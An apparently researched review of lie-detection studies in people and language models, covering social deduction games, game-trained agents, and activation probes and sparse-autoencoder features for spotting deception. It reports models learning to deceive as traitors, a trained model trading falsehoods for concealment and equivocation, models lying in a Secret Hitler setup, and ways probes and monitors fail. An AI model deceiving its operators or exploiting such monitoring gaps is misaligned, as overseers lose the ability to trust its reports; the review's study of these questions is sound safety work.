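*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people without training or special equipment judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, each judge saw and heard 16 people speak for just under a minute each, and half of the statements were lies. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

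Judges who only heard the speaker were right about whether they were lying 53% of the time, compared with 50.5% for those who saw silent video. In some experiments, having seen the speaker before raised accuracy from 52% to 56%. Practice seems to matter less. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones, and that individuals differed little in ability.

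These judges labeled 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, so they were only 1.2 times as likely to call a statement a lie when it was one as when it was true. Suppose Red in the Among Us example judges a statement by Blue with the same accuracy, and Blue would lie if he were an impostor and tell the truth otherwise. Judging the statement a lie should then raise Red's suspicion of Blue from 33% to just 38%.

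People may well do better than this in a social deduction game. They can compare several players' stories and see how everyone votes, whereas Bond and DePaulo's judges had only a brief encounter with a stranger.

### How accuracy depends on the number of lies

Park and Levine's model of lie detection starts from the gap between 61% and 47%. If people are better at recognising truths than lies, their overall accuracy depends on how many of the statements are true:

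accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

Bond and DePaulo's figures give 54% accuracy when truths and lies are equally common. Judges with the same ability should be right 60% of the time if only 10% of statements are lies, and 48% of the time if 90% are. When 10% are lies, someone who believed every statement would be right 90% of the time but catch no liars. Levine concludes that findings about accuracy do not generalise across base rates. For the same reason, a detector's precision in a game poorly predicts its precision in a company.

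Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the prediction in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people, reported in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. In all three, accuracy rose steadily with the share of truths, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it. Judee Burgoon, a communication researcher, disputes the theory behind the model. According to *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to Burgoon, Park and Levine's model implies that people's readiness to believe others makes them insensitive to lies, while Burgoon's theory holds that people do respond to whether someone is telling the truth.

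The formula also treats the two accuracy figures as fixed, although a judge who expects lies will probably be more suspicious. In Bond and DePaulo's data, in experiments where judges caught more lies, they also tended to doubt more truths. Bond and DePaulo attribute this mainly to differences in suspicion rather than in the ability to tell lies from truths.

A Werewolf player knows that someone is lying, so playing many games could make a person more suspicious elsewhere. If a judge became suspicious enough to catch 67% of lies but accept only 41% of truths, that judge would still be right 54% of the time when half of the statements are lies. The suspicion would do harm where most people are honest. If only 10% of statements were lies, the suspicious judge would be right 44% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary judge.

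### Lying with permission

A lie is "sanctioned" if the person in charge has asked for or allowed it. A student who lies at a researcher's request breaks no rule and usually risks nothing, and the same is true of a player who lies after drawing the werewolf card. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warned that such lies might differ in kind from unauthorised ones. The same distinction applies to language models. A model prompted to play a werewolf has permission to deceive, but a coding agent that invents a test result does not.

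Researchers can stage unsanctioned lies in a laboratory. *The behavioral correlates of sanctioned and unsanctioned deceptive communication* (Feeley and deTurck, 1998) describes an experiment with 93 students in which the researchers' accomplice drew some students into looking at the answers to a set of anagrams. An experimenter then asked some of these cheats to hide what they had done, which made their lies sanctioned. The others received no such request, so any lies they told were unsanctioned. A difficulty with such designs is that people who lie unprompted have chosen to, so they may be more practised liars than people told to lie by a researcher.

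*Exploring sanctioned and unsanctioned lies in interpersonal deception* reports an earlier experiment in which participants told the truth, a sanctioned lie or an unsanctioned lie in an interview. The three groups reported no differences in how nervous or involved they felt, and the interviewers noticed no differences in how they behaved. The paper takes this as support for the usual laboratory method of using sanctioned lies. But the interviewers also saw no difference between liars and honest people, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a subtler difference between the two kinds of lie.

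### Do higher stakes make lies easier to detect?

*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) provides stronger evidence for laboratory research. It combines data from 144 groups of liars and truth-tellers to test how well statistical formulas can separate lies from truths using several cues, such as what people said and how nervous they seemed. It estimates that the formulas would classify about 68% of new statements correctly. Human judges do much worse, but their task is harder because researchers fit the formulas to many similar statements after learning which were lies.

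Hartwig and Bond then checked whether lies become easier to detect as conditions get closer to real life. In 16 of the groups, people had strong reasons to lie. Most were covering up a crime, and a few were making false allegations of sexual abuse. Nobody had asked these people to lie, so the comparison also provides evidence about unsanctioned lying. The correlation between the formulas' predictions and the truth was 0.55 in these groups and 0.54 in groups with no special motive. It also did not differ significantly between students and other people, between emotional and unemotional statements, or between monologues, interviews and ordinary interactions.

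One possible explanation is that high stakes affect honest people too. An innocent suspect in a police interview also has a lot to lose and may look just as frightened as a guilty one. Similarly, Bond and DePaulo found that human judges watching silent video believed 54% of unmotivated speakers but only 47% of motivated ones. Their evidence on whether motivation makes it easier to tell lies from truths is mixed. It made no consistent difference when they compared different experiments, but in 20 experiments that varied speakers' motivation directly, lies were slightly easier to detect when speakers were motivated.

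Hartwig and Bond's result supports laboratory research, but it leaves open whether a detector fitted to one group would work on another. Each study they combined fitted formulas to its own speakers, so the formulas for students and for criminal suspects could rely on different cues. For example, students might give fewer details when lying than when telling the truth, while suspects might give more because they had prepared their stories. A formula fitted to either group could then be right 68% of the time within that group and do worse than chance on the other. Hartwig and Bond say high-stakes lies may have different cues, but leave the question to future research. One test would be to fit a formula to laboratory lies and run it unchanged on lies from criminal cases.

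### Games about betrayal

The experiments so far mostly concern one person lying to another, but a traitor has to deceive a group over time. Shuyuan Mary Ho, then a doctoral student at Syracuse University, wanted to study employees who betray their organisations. According to Syracuse iSchool's *insider threats and trustworthiness* (2009), no company would share its data, so Ho built an online team game for student volunteers. Each team's leader had an extra 200 units of imaginary money, and the game measured how trustworthy the other students thought the leader was. In *Trustworthiness in Virtual Organizations*, Ho describes the teammates as human "sensors" who can notice changes in someone's behaviour. In *Leader's dilemma game* (2015), Ho and Warkentin write that the design can give a fuller picture of a betrayal than existing data on insiders.

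*Demystifying Insider Threat* reports on a 2014 experiment with an online game in which an insider turns against the team partway through. This setup is closer to a hijacked AI agent than Werewolf is, because researchers can compare the team's messages before and after the insider turns. The group's language changed significantly after the turn. Such a change might alert a manager that something is wrong in a team, but it doesn't show who is responsible or how often such alerts would be false. The game was built because companies are secretive, so Ho had no real betrayals against which to check the cues.

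Norah Dunbar, Judee Burgoon and colleagues studied traitors in The Resistance, a game closely related to Avalon, with players in the United States, Israel, Singapore, Fiji, Zambia and Hong Kong. The researchers call the traitors spies and the honest players villagers. Players rated each other on qualities such as dominance, trustworthiness and nervousness after an opening ice-breaker, and again after every two rounds. Villagers rated other villagers as more trustworthy, more dominant and less nervous than spies.

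A formula using these ratings correctly identified 79% of villagers and 55% of spies. Adding changes in the ratings during the game raised these figures to 83% and 65%. Spies were then nearly four times as likely as villagers to be labeled spies, so the improved formula's verdict is much stronger evidence than a stranger's verdict on a one-minute statement.

Villagers could not use this formula during a game, however, because it requires knowing who the spies are. The researchers had that information and included only the villagers' ratings, since the spies knew everyone's role and their ratings would have been misleading. An operator who asks a team of AI agents to rate each other does not know which agents are compromised, and a compromised agent can give honest agents bad ratings.

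The accuracy figures come from cross-validation, in which researchers fit a formula to some of the data and test it on the rest. This tests how well the formula works on other players of The Resistance, not on real infiltrators. Even within the game, players in different countries looked for different things. Metzger lists the cues they said they used, which included nervousness, illogical behaviour and sounding too confident about one's role. Some players distrusted people for talking too much and others for being too quiet. Nunamaker says the best data came from games with eight experienced players, so novices may be a poor guide even to how experienced players behave in the same game.

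### From the laboratory to the street

None of these game studies followed the same people out of the game. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) did, but it studied generosity and cooperation. In London, 363 people played seven games that economists use to measure these traits. In a dictator game, for example, one player decides how to split £10 with a stranger. On another day, as participants left the laboratory, a research assistant asked each of them for one of five things: help carrying boxes, the loan of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

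Of 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them, such as whether people would carry a box, only one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. LSE's *Carrying firewood* summarises the version published in 2019, which reports one significant correlation out of 40, and none after correcting for the number of tests. The same people did behave fairly consistently from one game to another, with about two thirds of the correlations between games reaching significance, so the games measured something stable about how people play them.

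Each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship, and one probably exists. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.14 between behaviour in games and in the field, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez also found that a game can predict behavior much better if it resembles the situation being predicted. They changed the dictator game step by step, so that players gave to someone in real need, used money they had earned, and met someone face to face. As the game gained these features, giving in it more closely matched what the same people later gave to a charity collector on their campus. But the changes did not improve its predictions of who would follow an emailed link about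 volunteering, a situation they were not designed to mimic.

Findings about people's generosity may not apply to lie detection or to language models. Transfer could be worse for AI agents than for people because written messages lack vocal cues, or better because researchers can replay the same conversation many times with some models and record all their internal activity. The human research is still a reason to test transfer directly, by taking a player or detector trained on games and trying it, unchanged, on agents doing other work. Good results in several games can't replace that test, since Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's participants also behaved consistently across games, yet their choices in those games poorly predicted their behavior elsewhere.

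## Do skills trained in these games carry over to other games and tasks?

Researchers can test this directly with language models by training a model in some games, then testing it elsewhere without further training. Two studies from late 2026 use this method and seem to disagree. In one, He and colleagues report that a model rewarded only for winning also improves in games it did not train on. In the other, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report that such rewards do not reliably teach social deduction.

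### Training on wins and losses

He et al. trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and looked most closely at the one with 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate the winners' turns from 292 games of Werewolves, Undercover and Insider played by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B.

The model then trained by reinforcement learning, playing one seat while frozen copies of the imitation-trained model filled the rest of its team and Gemma played the other side. It played each starting deal eight times, and training strengthened the choices it had made in the games that went better than average for that deal. Apart from a penalty for malformed moves, the only feedback was whether its side had won, so it got no feedback on whether its suspicions were correct.

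After 180 rounds of updates, the model played as a whole team in 360 games of the three kinds it had trained on and 360 of the three held-out kinds, one of which was Resistance. In Spyfall, three players know a secret location and a spy does not. In Chameleon, four players know a secret word, and the Chameleon has to give a convincing one-word clue without knowing it. A caught Chameleon can still win by guessing the word.

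| | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in trained games | 33% | 57% | 81% |
| Wins in held-out games | 39% | 40% | 54% |
| Wins on the honest side, against Gemma | 26% | 44% | 61% |
| Wins on the honest side, against a new opponent | 31% | 41% | 57% |
| Wins on the traitors' side, against Gemma | 46% | 52% | 74% |
| Wins on the traitors' side, against a new opponent | 27% | 38% | 38% |
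| Honest votes for a traitor, held-out games | 38% | 47% | 64% |

The first two rows and the last are from games against Gemma, and the four rows in between combine all six games. The new opponent is Qwen3.8-27B.

The honest side kept its gains when the opponent changed. Reinforcement learning raised its win rate by 17 percentage points against Gemma and 16 against the new opponent. It raised the traitors' win rate by 22 points against Gemma but not at all against the new opponent. He et al. suggest that the model had learned lies that worked specifically on Gemma. Other training setups also teach models to hide. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model played every role in Werewolf during training, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

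Transferring to a different game was harder. Overall, training added 48 points to the model's win rate in the games it trained on and 16 points in held-out games. Imitation contributed almost nothing to the 16-point gain. Reinforcement learning added only 7 points for the largest model and 4 for the smallest in the held-out games.

Even the 16-point figure is probably too high. When He and colleagues repeated the main run, the new model did just as well in the trained games, at 81.4%. In the held-out games, it reached 51.4% after 60 updates, then fell to 38.1% by update 180, slightly below the untrained model. Ten runs of a lighter version of the training ended between 41% and 51%, averaging 46%. The researchers also acknowledge choosing which stage of the main run to report by looking at its held-out results. A gain of about six points over imitation is more typical than the main run's 15.

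### Where the held-out wins came from

The overall win rate is a poor measure of traitor inference, because the model plays the traitors in half of the games. In the held-out games, it won 52 of 60 as the Resistance spies and 58 of 60 as the Chameleon. Those 110 wins, more than half of its total of about 196, didn't require it to find a traitor. Some of the improvement was also very simple. Spies on a Resistance mission sabotaged it 64% of the time after imitation and 98% after reinforcement learning.

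The overall win rate can also make traitor inference look worse than it is. Another 60 updates cut the held-out win rate from 54% to 45%, which He and colleagues attribute to the model overfitting to its training games. But all of this drop came from the Resistance spies and the Chameleon, who won 43 fewer games. In the other 240 held-out games, wins rose slightly, from about 86 to 94. The share of honest players' votes that went to a traitor was 65%, almost the same as before, so the model had become worse at playing the traitor in unfamiliar games but not at voting for one. The same may be true of the rerun that fell to 38.1%, since an overall win rate doesn't show which side lost the games.

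Votes are therefore a better measure. The held-out votes come from Spyfall and Chameleon, because Resistance players don't vote anyone out. Picking another player at random would be right 33% of the time in the first round of Spyfall and 25% of the time in Chameleon. The untrained model's 38% was not much better than that, so 64% is a substantial improvement. It was also unusually high, since the ten lighter runs ended between 44% and 62%, compared with 47% after imitation. The figure rose in nine of those ten runs.

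### Better votes without better inference

A player can vote correctly by following someone else. In Werewolves, reinforcement learning increased how often Seers announced what they had learned at night, from 35% of speeches to 63%. Unanimous votes among villagers also rose, from 35% of rounds to 64%. In one game, the Seer reported that Donald was a villager and accused Kathleen and Laura, who were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted". The other three villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four voted for Kathleen, who was a werewolf.

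This is good Werewolf strategy, but only one of the four had worked anything out. If the Seer were sabotaging the group, as in Fauchard and colleagues' experiment, the same habit would produce four wrong votes. Agents in an AI team that repeat each other's accusations would also be easy to infect.

The honest players may also have learned to recognise their own side by its writing style. In these tests, one model plays all the honest members and a different model plays all the traitors, so a player could do well by suspecting whoever writes differently. Villagers who copy each other would make this even easier. Style can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues also trained a version in which one model played both sides, so style couldn't distinguish them. After 40 updates, that version won 68.6% of the trained games against Gemma, about as many as the main version after the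 same number of updates. But it won only 42.8% of the held-out games, and its training later collapsed. It matters how much of the improvement depends on style, because a hijacked agent that runs on the same model as the other agents wouldn't write differently from them.

Ye and colleagues measured winning and inference separately, and found that their largest Werewolf model learned to win more often without getting better at inference. The model first trained on games in which expert players had written down their reasoning. It then trained on its own games against a variety of opponents, using labels that marked individual actions as good or bad. This second stage raised its average win rate from 55% to 61%. But its accuracy at identifying which side each player was on in 51 recorded games fell slightly, from 79.3% to 78.4%, and its score for identifying werewolves didn't change. The additional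 wins must have come mainly from something else, such as better use of special powers. The first stage had improved inference much more, since a model of the same size with neither stage of training was right only 63.9% of the time.

Ye and colleagues' trained model did less well when the Hunter replaced the Guard, with its win rate against GPT-4o falling from 65% to 46%. It still had the highest average win rate across all opponents, but only by 56.3% to GPT-4o's 56.0%. They describe this as strong generalisation, which seems generous because changing one role removed most of the model's lead.

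### Rewarding correct suspicions

Zhang and colleagues began with an experiment similar to He and colleagues'. In each of six games, the model they were training played one seat among untrained models and earned a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. Its win rate in Werewolf reached about 88% during training but ended at about 38%. In Avalon, it rose from 23% to 39% but averaged only 25% over training. The clearest success was Secret Hitler, a game with elections and policy votes, where it ended at about 63%.

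The researchers then trained models on inference alone. Given part of a game's transcript, a model predicted each player's side and earned a reward for being right. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. Three other models gained between 6 and 11 points. In Werewolf, where the task was to name the werewolves, five models gained between 9 and 21 points.

Qwen2.5-7B seems to have learned to use the votes and mission results that build up during a game. In one run, its accuracy rose from about 58% to 71% at the first mission and from about 41% to 80% at the third. A model that had learned only how many players are usually good would do no better late in a game than early on. Learning that number could still explain some of the rise from 55%, because a model that called everyone good in a six-player game with two traitors would be right about 67% of players.

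These figures describe progress during training, in the same game the model was learning. Zhang and colleagues did not test any of their models on a held-out game. The paper calls one curve a placeholder for an unfinished run, so some of its results are provisional.

They did test new opponents, after training all the honest players in nine-player Werewolf together, with rewards for identifying werewolves and for getting others to vote as intended. The team won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine different models. Its F1 score for identifying werewolves, which combines precision with the share of werewolves found, was between 0.52 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that the skill carries over to new opponents, as it did for He and colleagues' honest side. The evidence would be stronger with the untrained model's scores against the same nine opponents for comparison. All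 the honest players again ran on one model and the werewolves usually on another, so differences in style may have helped here as well.

*AVCORP* (2026) avoids that problem by testing its detectors on 20 games between people, after training them on 225 Avalon games from its own collection. Every trained detector inferred roles better than the untrained model from round to round, mainly because it found more of the traitors. Whether the final verdict also improved depended on the training method and the prompt. For a company with few compromised agents, finding more of them matters less than lowering the false-positive rate. The detectors were tested with different players but not on a different game, and the paper leaves a test on Werewolf to future work.

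### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

He et al. and Zhang et al. disagree less than they seem to, because they started from different points and measured different things.

Before reinforcement learning began, He and colleagues' model had learned to play competently by imitation, winning 57% of the games it was trained on. Its teammates had the same training, whereas Zhang and colleagues surrounded their model with untrained players. If a model and its teammates play badly, a correct suspicion often ends in defeat anyway, so the model learns very little from a reward for winning. The effect of this difference between the studies is unknown, since He and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning without imitation.

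How each study measured success probably matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues tracked a single player's results during training. A villager who correctly identifies a werewolf has only one vote, so the village can still lose because of how the others vote. In He and colleagues' tests, the trained model played every seat on its team, so any improvement applied to every player on the team.

Some games also reward inference more directly than others. If a single inference decides the game, a reward for winning is almost a reward for inference. In Avalon, the Assassin can win at the end by naming Merlin. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model only as the Assassin, win-or-lose rewards produced steady improvement, whereas results for three other Avalon roles stayed erratic. Similarly, in Insider, one of He and colleagues' training games, if the players guess the secret word, the honest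 side then wins only by voting for the right person.

In most roles, though, rewarding good decisions seems to work better than rewarding victory. Ye and colleagues compared their labels for individual actions with a simpler method that labeled all the winners' actions good and all the losers' actions bad. The average win rate was 54.5% with their labels and 45.8% with the simpler method.

Persuasion without inference can even be harmful, because a player who is good at steering votes does more damage when its suspicions are wrong. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, prompting Qwen3-4B to plan how to influence the other players cut its win rate in Werewolf from 21% to 12%. When the prompt also made it write down whom it suspected, it won 34% of its games.

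However, a company can't train a detector on its live agents by rewarding correct suspicions unless it already knows which agents are compromised.

### When the question changes

Moving to a new game changes the rules, the evidence and the roles at once. Researchers have made smaller changes in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Players need this ability to see through a bluff. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about characters who know different things, again using reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

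One set of questions concerned conversations that people join and leave, so some miss what others say. When the model had to choose between two answers about a person's belief, training raised its accuracy from 27% to 91.5%. Part of the gain may have come from correcting a consistent bias, since 27% is worse than guessing. The researchers then asked for a list of everyone who knew a particular fact or could answer a particular question. This required the same kind of reasoning about the same kind of conversations, but the trained model scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43%. On a separate benchmark called OpenToM, seven differently trained models scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% without training.

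Sarangi and Salam argue that the model had instead learned patterns in the templates used to write the stories. Some questions stack beliefs on top of each other, as in "Anne thinks that Ben thinks that Carol thinks". Before training, the model did worse on questions with more levels, as a person would. After training on questions with up to three levels, it scored 73% with one level, 87% with three and 94% with four, which it had never seen. Sarangi and Salam argue that the template patterns become more useful as the questions get longer.

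*TOM-RL* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, reporting that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3,200 questions generalised well, including to unseen datasets. However, its main result is a score of 84.5% on the same set of stacked-belief questions, where a high score is weak evidence of understanding. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that a model can score up to 99% on some theory-of-mind tasks by using accidental patterns in the data. A model could therefore do well on a new dataset because the old and new datasets share these patterns.

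Sarangi and Salam (2026) also report in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* that models sometimes improved on unfamiliar benchmarks, but these gains appeared unpredictably during training and did not extend to other unfamiliar benchmarks. Similarly, in the rerun by He and colleagues, held-out gains came and went while results in the trained games stayed high. Both studies used fairly small models, and larger ones might learn more general skills. He and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model is weak evidence against this, because reinforcement learning improved its held-out win rate by only 7 points.

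A detector has to cope with this kind of change. A Werewolf player has to identify which player is a werewolf, while an operator might ask whether a code change is sabotage or which agent first introduced a false claim. If a model can't use what it has learned when a question asks for a list instead of a choice, good results in Werewolf are weak evidence that it would answer the operator's questions well.

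### Outside the games

He and colleagues ran one test that wasn't a game, AI-LieDar, which puts a model in conversations where it has a reason to hide something, such as a known fault in a product it is selling. GPT-6-Luna played the customer or other human and judged whether the model told the truth, told a partial lie by concealing or dodging the issue, or stated a falsehood.

| | Truthful | Partial lie | Falsehood |
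|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning made the model less likely to state falsehoods but no more truthful, because it concealed information and equivocated instead. The same change had happened in the games, where the model, when playing a traitor, made fewer statements it knew to be false but more often accused players it knew to be innocent. Other players can check a false statement against the record of the game more easily than they can refute an accusation.

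This is good evidence that a habit learned in these games can appear in a quite different setting. But the test measures the model's own honesty, not its ability to identify a traitor, so it isn't evidence about traitor inference. If anything, it is a reason for caution about using game-trained models as monitors. Checking a monitor's statements against a log catches falsehoods more reliably than omissions.

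The model's results across 17 competitive games also suggest that its new skills are fairly narrow. Its overall rating rose because it improved at games with hidden roles. Its ratings in bluffing games without hidden teams and in social strategy games did not change significantly.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether training a model in social deduction games makes it better at finding a saboteur in a team doing ordinary work. Researchers already have what such a test needs, including models from before and after game training and teams with planted traitors. The test should also include teams in which every agent is honest, because all six of He and colleagues' games contain at least one traitor, so their model has had no chance to learn that a team may have none.

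## Do lie detectors and activation probes carry over from games to other settings?

Researchers have tested lie detectors in many more settings than they have tested game-trained players, because a detector only has to score what another model says or does.

### How to train a probe

A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token gets a list of numbers, its activations. Phi-4, the model that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso probed, has 40 layers and 5,120 activations per token at each of them. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

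P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀h₅₁₂₀ + b))

The h values are the activations, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso started with datasets of honest and dishonest text. In one, the model was instructed to pretend to be either honest or dishonest. They ran the text through Phi-4 and saved the activations from layer 20 for the last ten tokens of each example. They then adjusted w and b, without changing Phi-4 itself, until dishonest examples scored high and honest ones low. They kept a fifth of each dataset for testing.

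A probe can learn to use any difference that separates honest from dishonest examples. If the dishonest examples also mention dishonesty more often, the probe can do well by responding to the topic. Many different sets of weights usually work. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on different small samples of the same data, and the probes had quite different weights but were about equally accurate.

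### What did the Among Us probes recognise?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe on examples from outside the game, then tested it on Among Us. Its AUROC was 0.94 for lying, which they define as intentionally saying something false, and 0.99 for deception, which also includes true statements and actions meant to mislead.

These figures show transfer into a game, but an operator needs a detector trained on a game to work elsewhere. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also say that probes trained on Among Us detect deception in other settings, but those settings were the other training datasets, not agents at work. None of the probes trained on deception worked on factual questions with wrong answers when the model hadn't been told to be dishonest. Their explanation is that the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone there.

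They also varied how much of the game's record the probe could use. Each row of the table adds something to the row above. The first column of results covers all actions, 77% of which are not speech.

| Text available | AUROC, all actions | AUROC, speech only |
|---|---|---|
| The action or speech alone | 0.653 | 0.984 |
| Plus the player's private reasoning | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Plus the information the game gave the player | 0.938 | 0.967 |
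| Plus the system prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores in the last row mean very little, because the system prompt tells an impostor that it is an impostor and names all the impostors. A program that searched for those words would also score 1.000. An impostor's private reasoning can also reveal its role, as in one example from the paper that mentions a player the impostor has already killed. Without the reasoning, the probe was only modestly better than chance across all actions, even though only impostors can take some of them, such as killing and using vents.

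The 0.984 for speech alone is more impressive, because no prompt gives the role away. But the probe can hardly be detecting false statements, because whether "I was fixing the wiring in Security" is true depends on what happened in the game, which this version of the test leaves out. The probe must be responding to how impostors talk or what they talk about. That could reflect an intention to deceive, or just the vocabulary of someone playing an impostor. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso saw the probe's score rise on harmless uses of words like "suspicion", and they acknowledge that it may work for "uninteresting reasons" such as detecting words associated with each role. In Werewolf, however, Fauchard and colleagues found that saboteurs' public statements overlapped heavily with those of honest players.

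The deception labels have a similar problem, because they closely match the impostor role. GPT-4o-mini assigned them after reading each player's role and private reasoning. A probe that recognised only the role would therefore do extremely well on deception and less well on lying, since impostors sometimes tell the truth. The probe trained on Among Us fits this pattern, with an AUROC of 1.000 for deception and 0.863 for lying. If it did learn to recognise the role, it may be of little use for detecting a hijacked coding agent, whose system prompt still describes an ordinary programmer.

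### Deception features that missed lies

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) reports that tools for reading a model's activations missed obvious lies in a game based on Secret Hitler. The model reads an invented record of earlier rounds instead of playing them. In this record it is the Fascist leader, and the other players then demand to know which side it is on. It will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models lied at least once, although some were given as few as two trials.

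The tools were sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Another language model labels each feature based on the text that activates it. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception features up or down did not stop the model from lying, although turning down a banana feature did stop it from mentioning bananas.

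This doesn't contradict the Among Us results, because the two studies looked for deception in different ways. Training a probe finds whichever combination of activations separates honest from dishonest examples. DeLeeuw and colleagues instead searched for features by label, and a label can be wrong or too narrow. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried features in Among Us, but picked those that differed most between honest and dishonest answers. The best one, with an AUROC of 0.967, had a label about promoting honesty, so a search for deception labels could easily have missed it. Another, labeled as contexts involving deception, scored 0.182, so it was usually more active for honest players. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso couldn't make impostors honest by adjusting features either, as the impostors carried on as before or produced nonsense.

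DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama, and the features clearly separated responses that made the trade from refusals. However, this compares trades with refusals rather than lies with truths. The features that differed most concerned subjects such as securities regulation and code for executing trades, and would probably separate a legal trade from a refusal just as well.

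### Are AI players better at deceiving than at detecting?

A finding about models can carry over even if a probe doesn't. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's finding that advanced models are gaining an advantage in deceiving but not in detecting comes from 2,054 games, in which they gave each of 18 models two ratings based on the Elo system used in chess. If an impostor has rating R and the crewmates' ratings average C, the impostor's expected chance of winning is:

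E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400))

A 100-point rating advantage corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. After the game, the impostor's "deception" rating rises by 32(1 − E) if it won and falls by 32E if it lost, where E is its predicted chance of winning. Crewmates have a similar "detection" rating. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the other models, but smaller models without reasoning training were about as good at detection.

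The detection rating measures traitor inference only indirectly, because it rises when the crew wins by finishing its tasks, even if nobody has identified an impostor. A skilled crewmate also probably affects the result less than a skilled impostor does, since there are five crewmates and two impostors. The ratings may therefore understate how much models differ at detection. The share of votes cast against impostors would be a better measure. The models date from April 2025 or earlier.

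Golechha and Garriga-Alonso point out that the games measure a model's ability to deceive, not its willingness. An impostor has to deceive to win, so a model's skill in that role may not predict whether it would try to deceive its operator.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared AI deceivers with human ones in the game Mafia. The study ran 35 games among GPT-4o agents and took 28 games among people from an earlier dataset. GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of both, with the roles removed, and named the two players it thought were mafia. It got at least one right in 52% of the AI transcripts and 59% of the human ones, compared with 38% and 40% for random guesses. It got both right in 8% of the AI transcripts and 13% of the human ones.

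Kao and colleagues conclude that the AI players were better deceivers, but the detector did only six or seven percentage points worse on the AI games, which is too small a difference to show this. They tested the detector on each game several times, stopping the transcript after different days, which gave 111 AI transcripts and 87 human ones. Even if these were all independent, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. By day 4 the detector did better on the AI games, at 78% to 62.5%, although only 17 games lasted that long.

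The two sets of games also differed greatly in length, with AI games averaging about 29,500 words and human games about 430. Kao and colleagues doubt that the length overwhelmed the detector, because it did better when it read more days. But a detector can also fail because innocent players look guilty. In one AI game, the detector accused a bystander partly because other players kept voting for him, and that mistake is weak evidence of how well the mafia were lying.

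### New kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, tests how well detectors work on different kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest answers that four models produced. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it isn't pressured to lie. In one dataset, models try to convince a user of something false about themselves, such as that they are human. In another, they deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions.

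In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained six types of probe for a Mistral model on other data and tested them on four of these datasets. The probes' average AUROCs were between 0.41 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. The model's activations therefore differed between lies and honest answers, but the probes trained on other data did not detect the difference.

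The logistic regression probe, which uses the formula given earlier, reached 0.84 when models claimed to be something they weren't. When they denied hazardous knowledge, it scored only 0.13, so it usually rated an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie. Reversing its scores would raise the second result to 0.87 but lower the first to 0.16. The wording of the answers helps explain why this dataset is so difficult. In the Llama version, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing something, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. Al Zami and colleagues calculate that checking whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A probe that has learned to associate such denials with honesty will score badly on this dataset.

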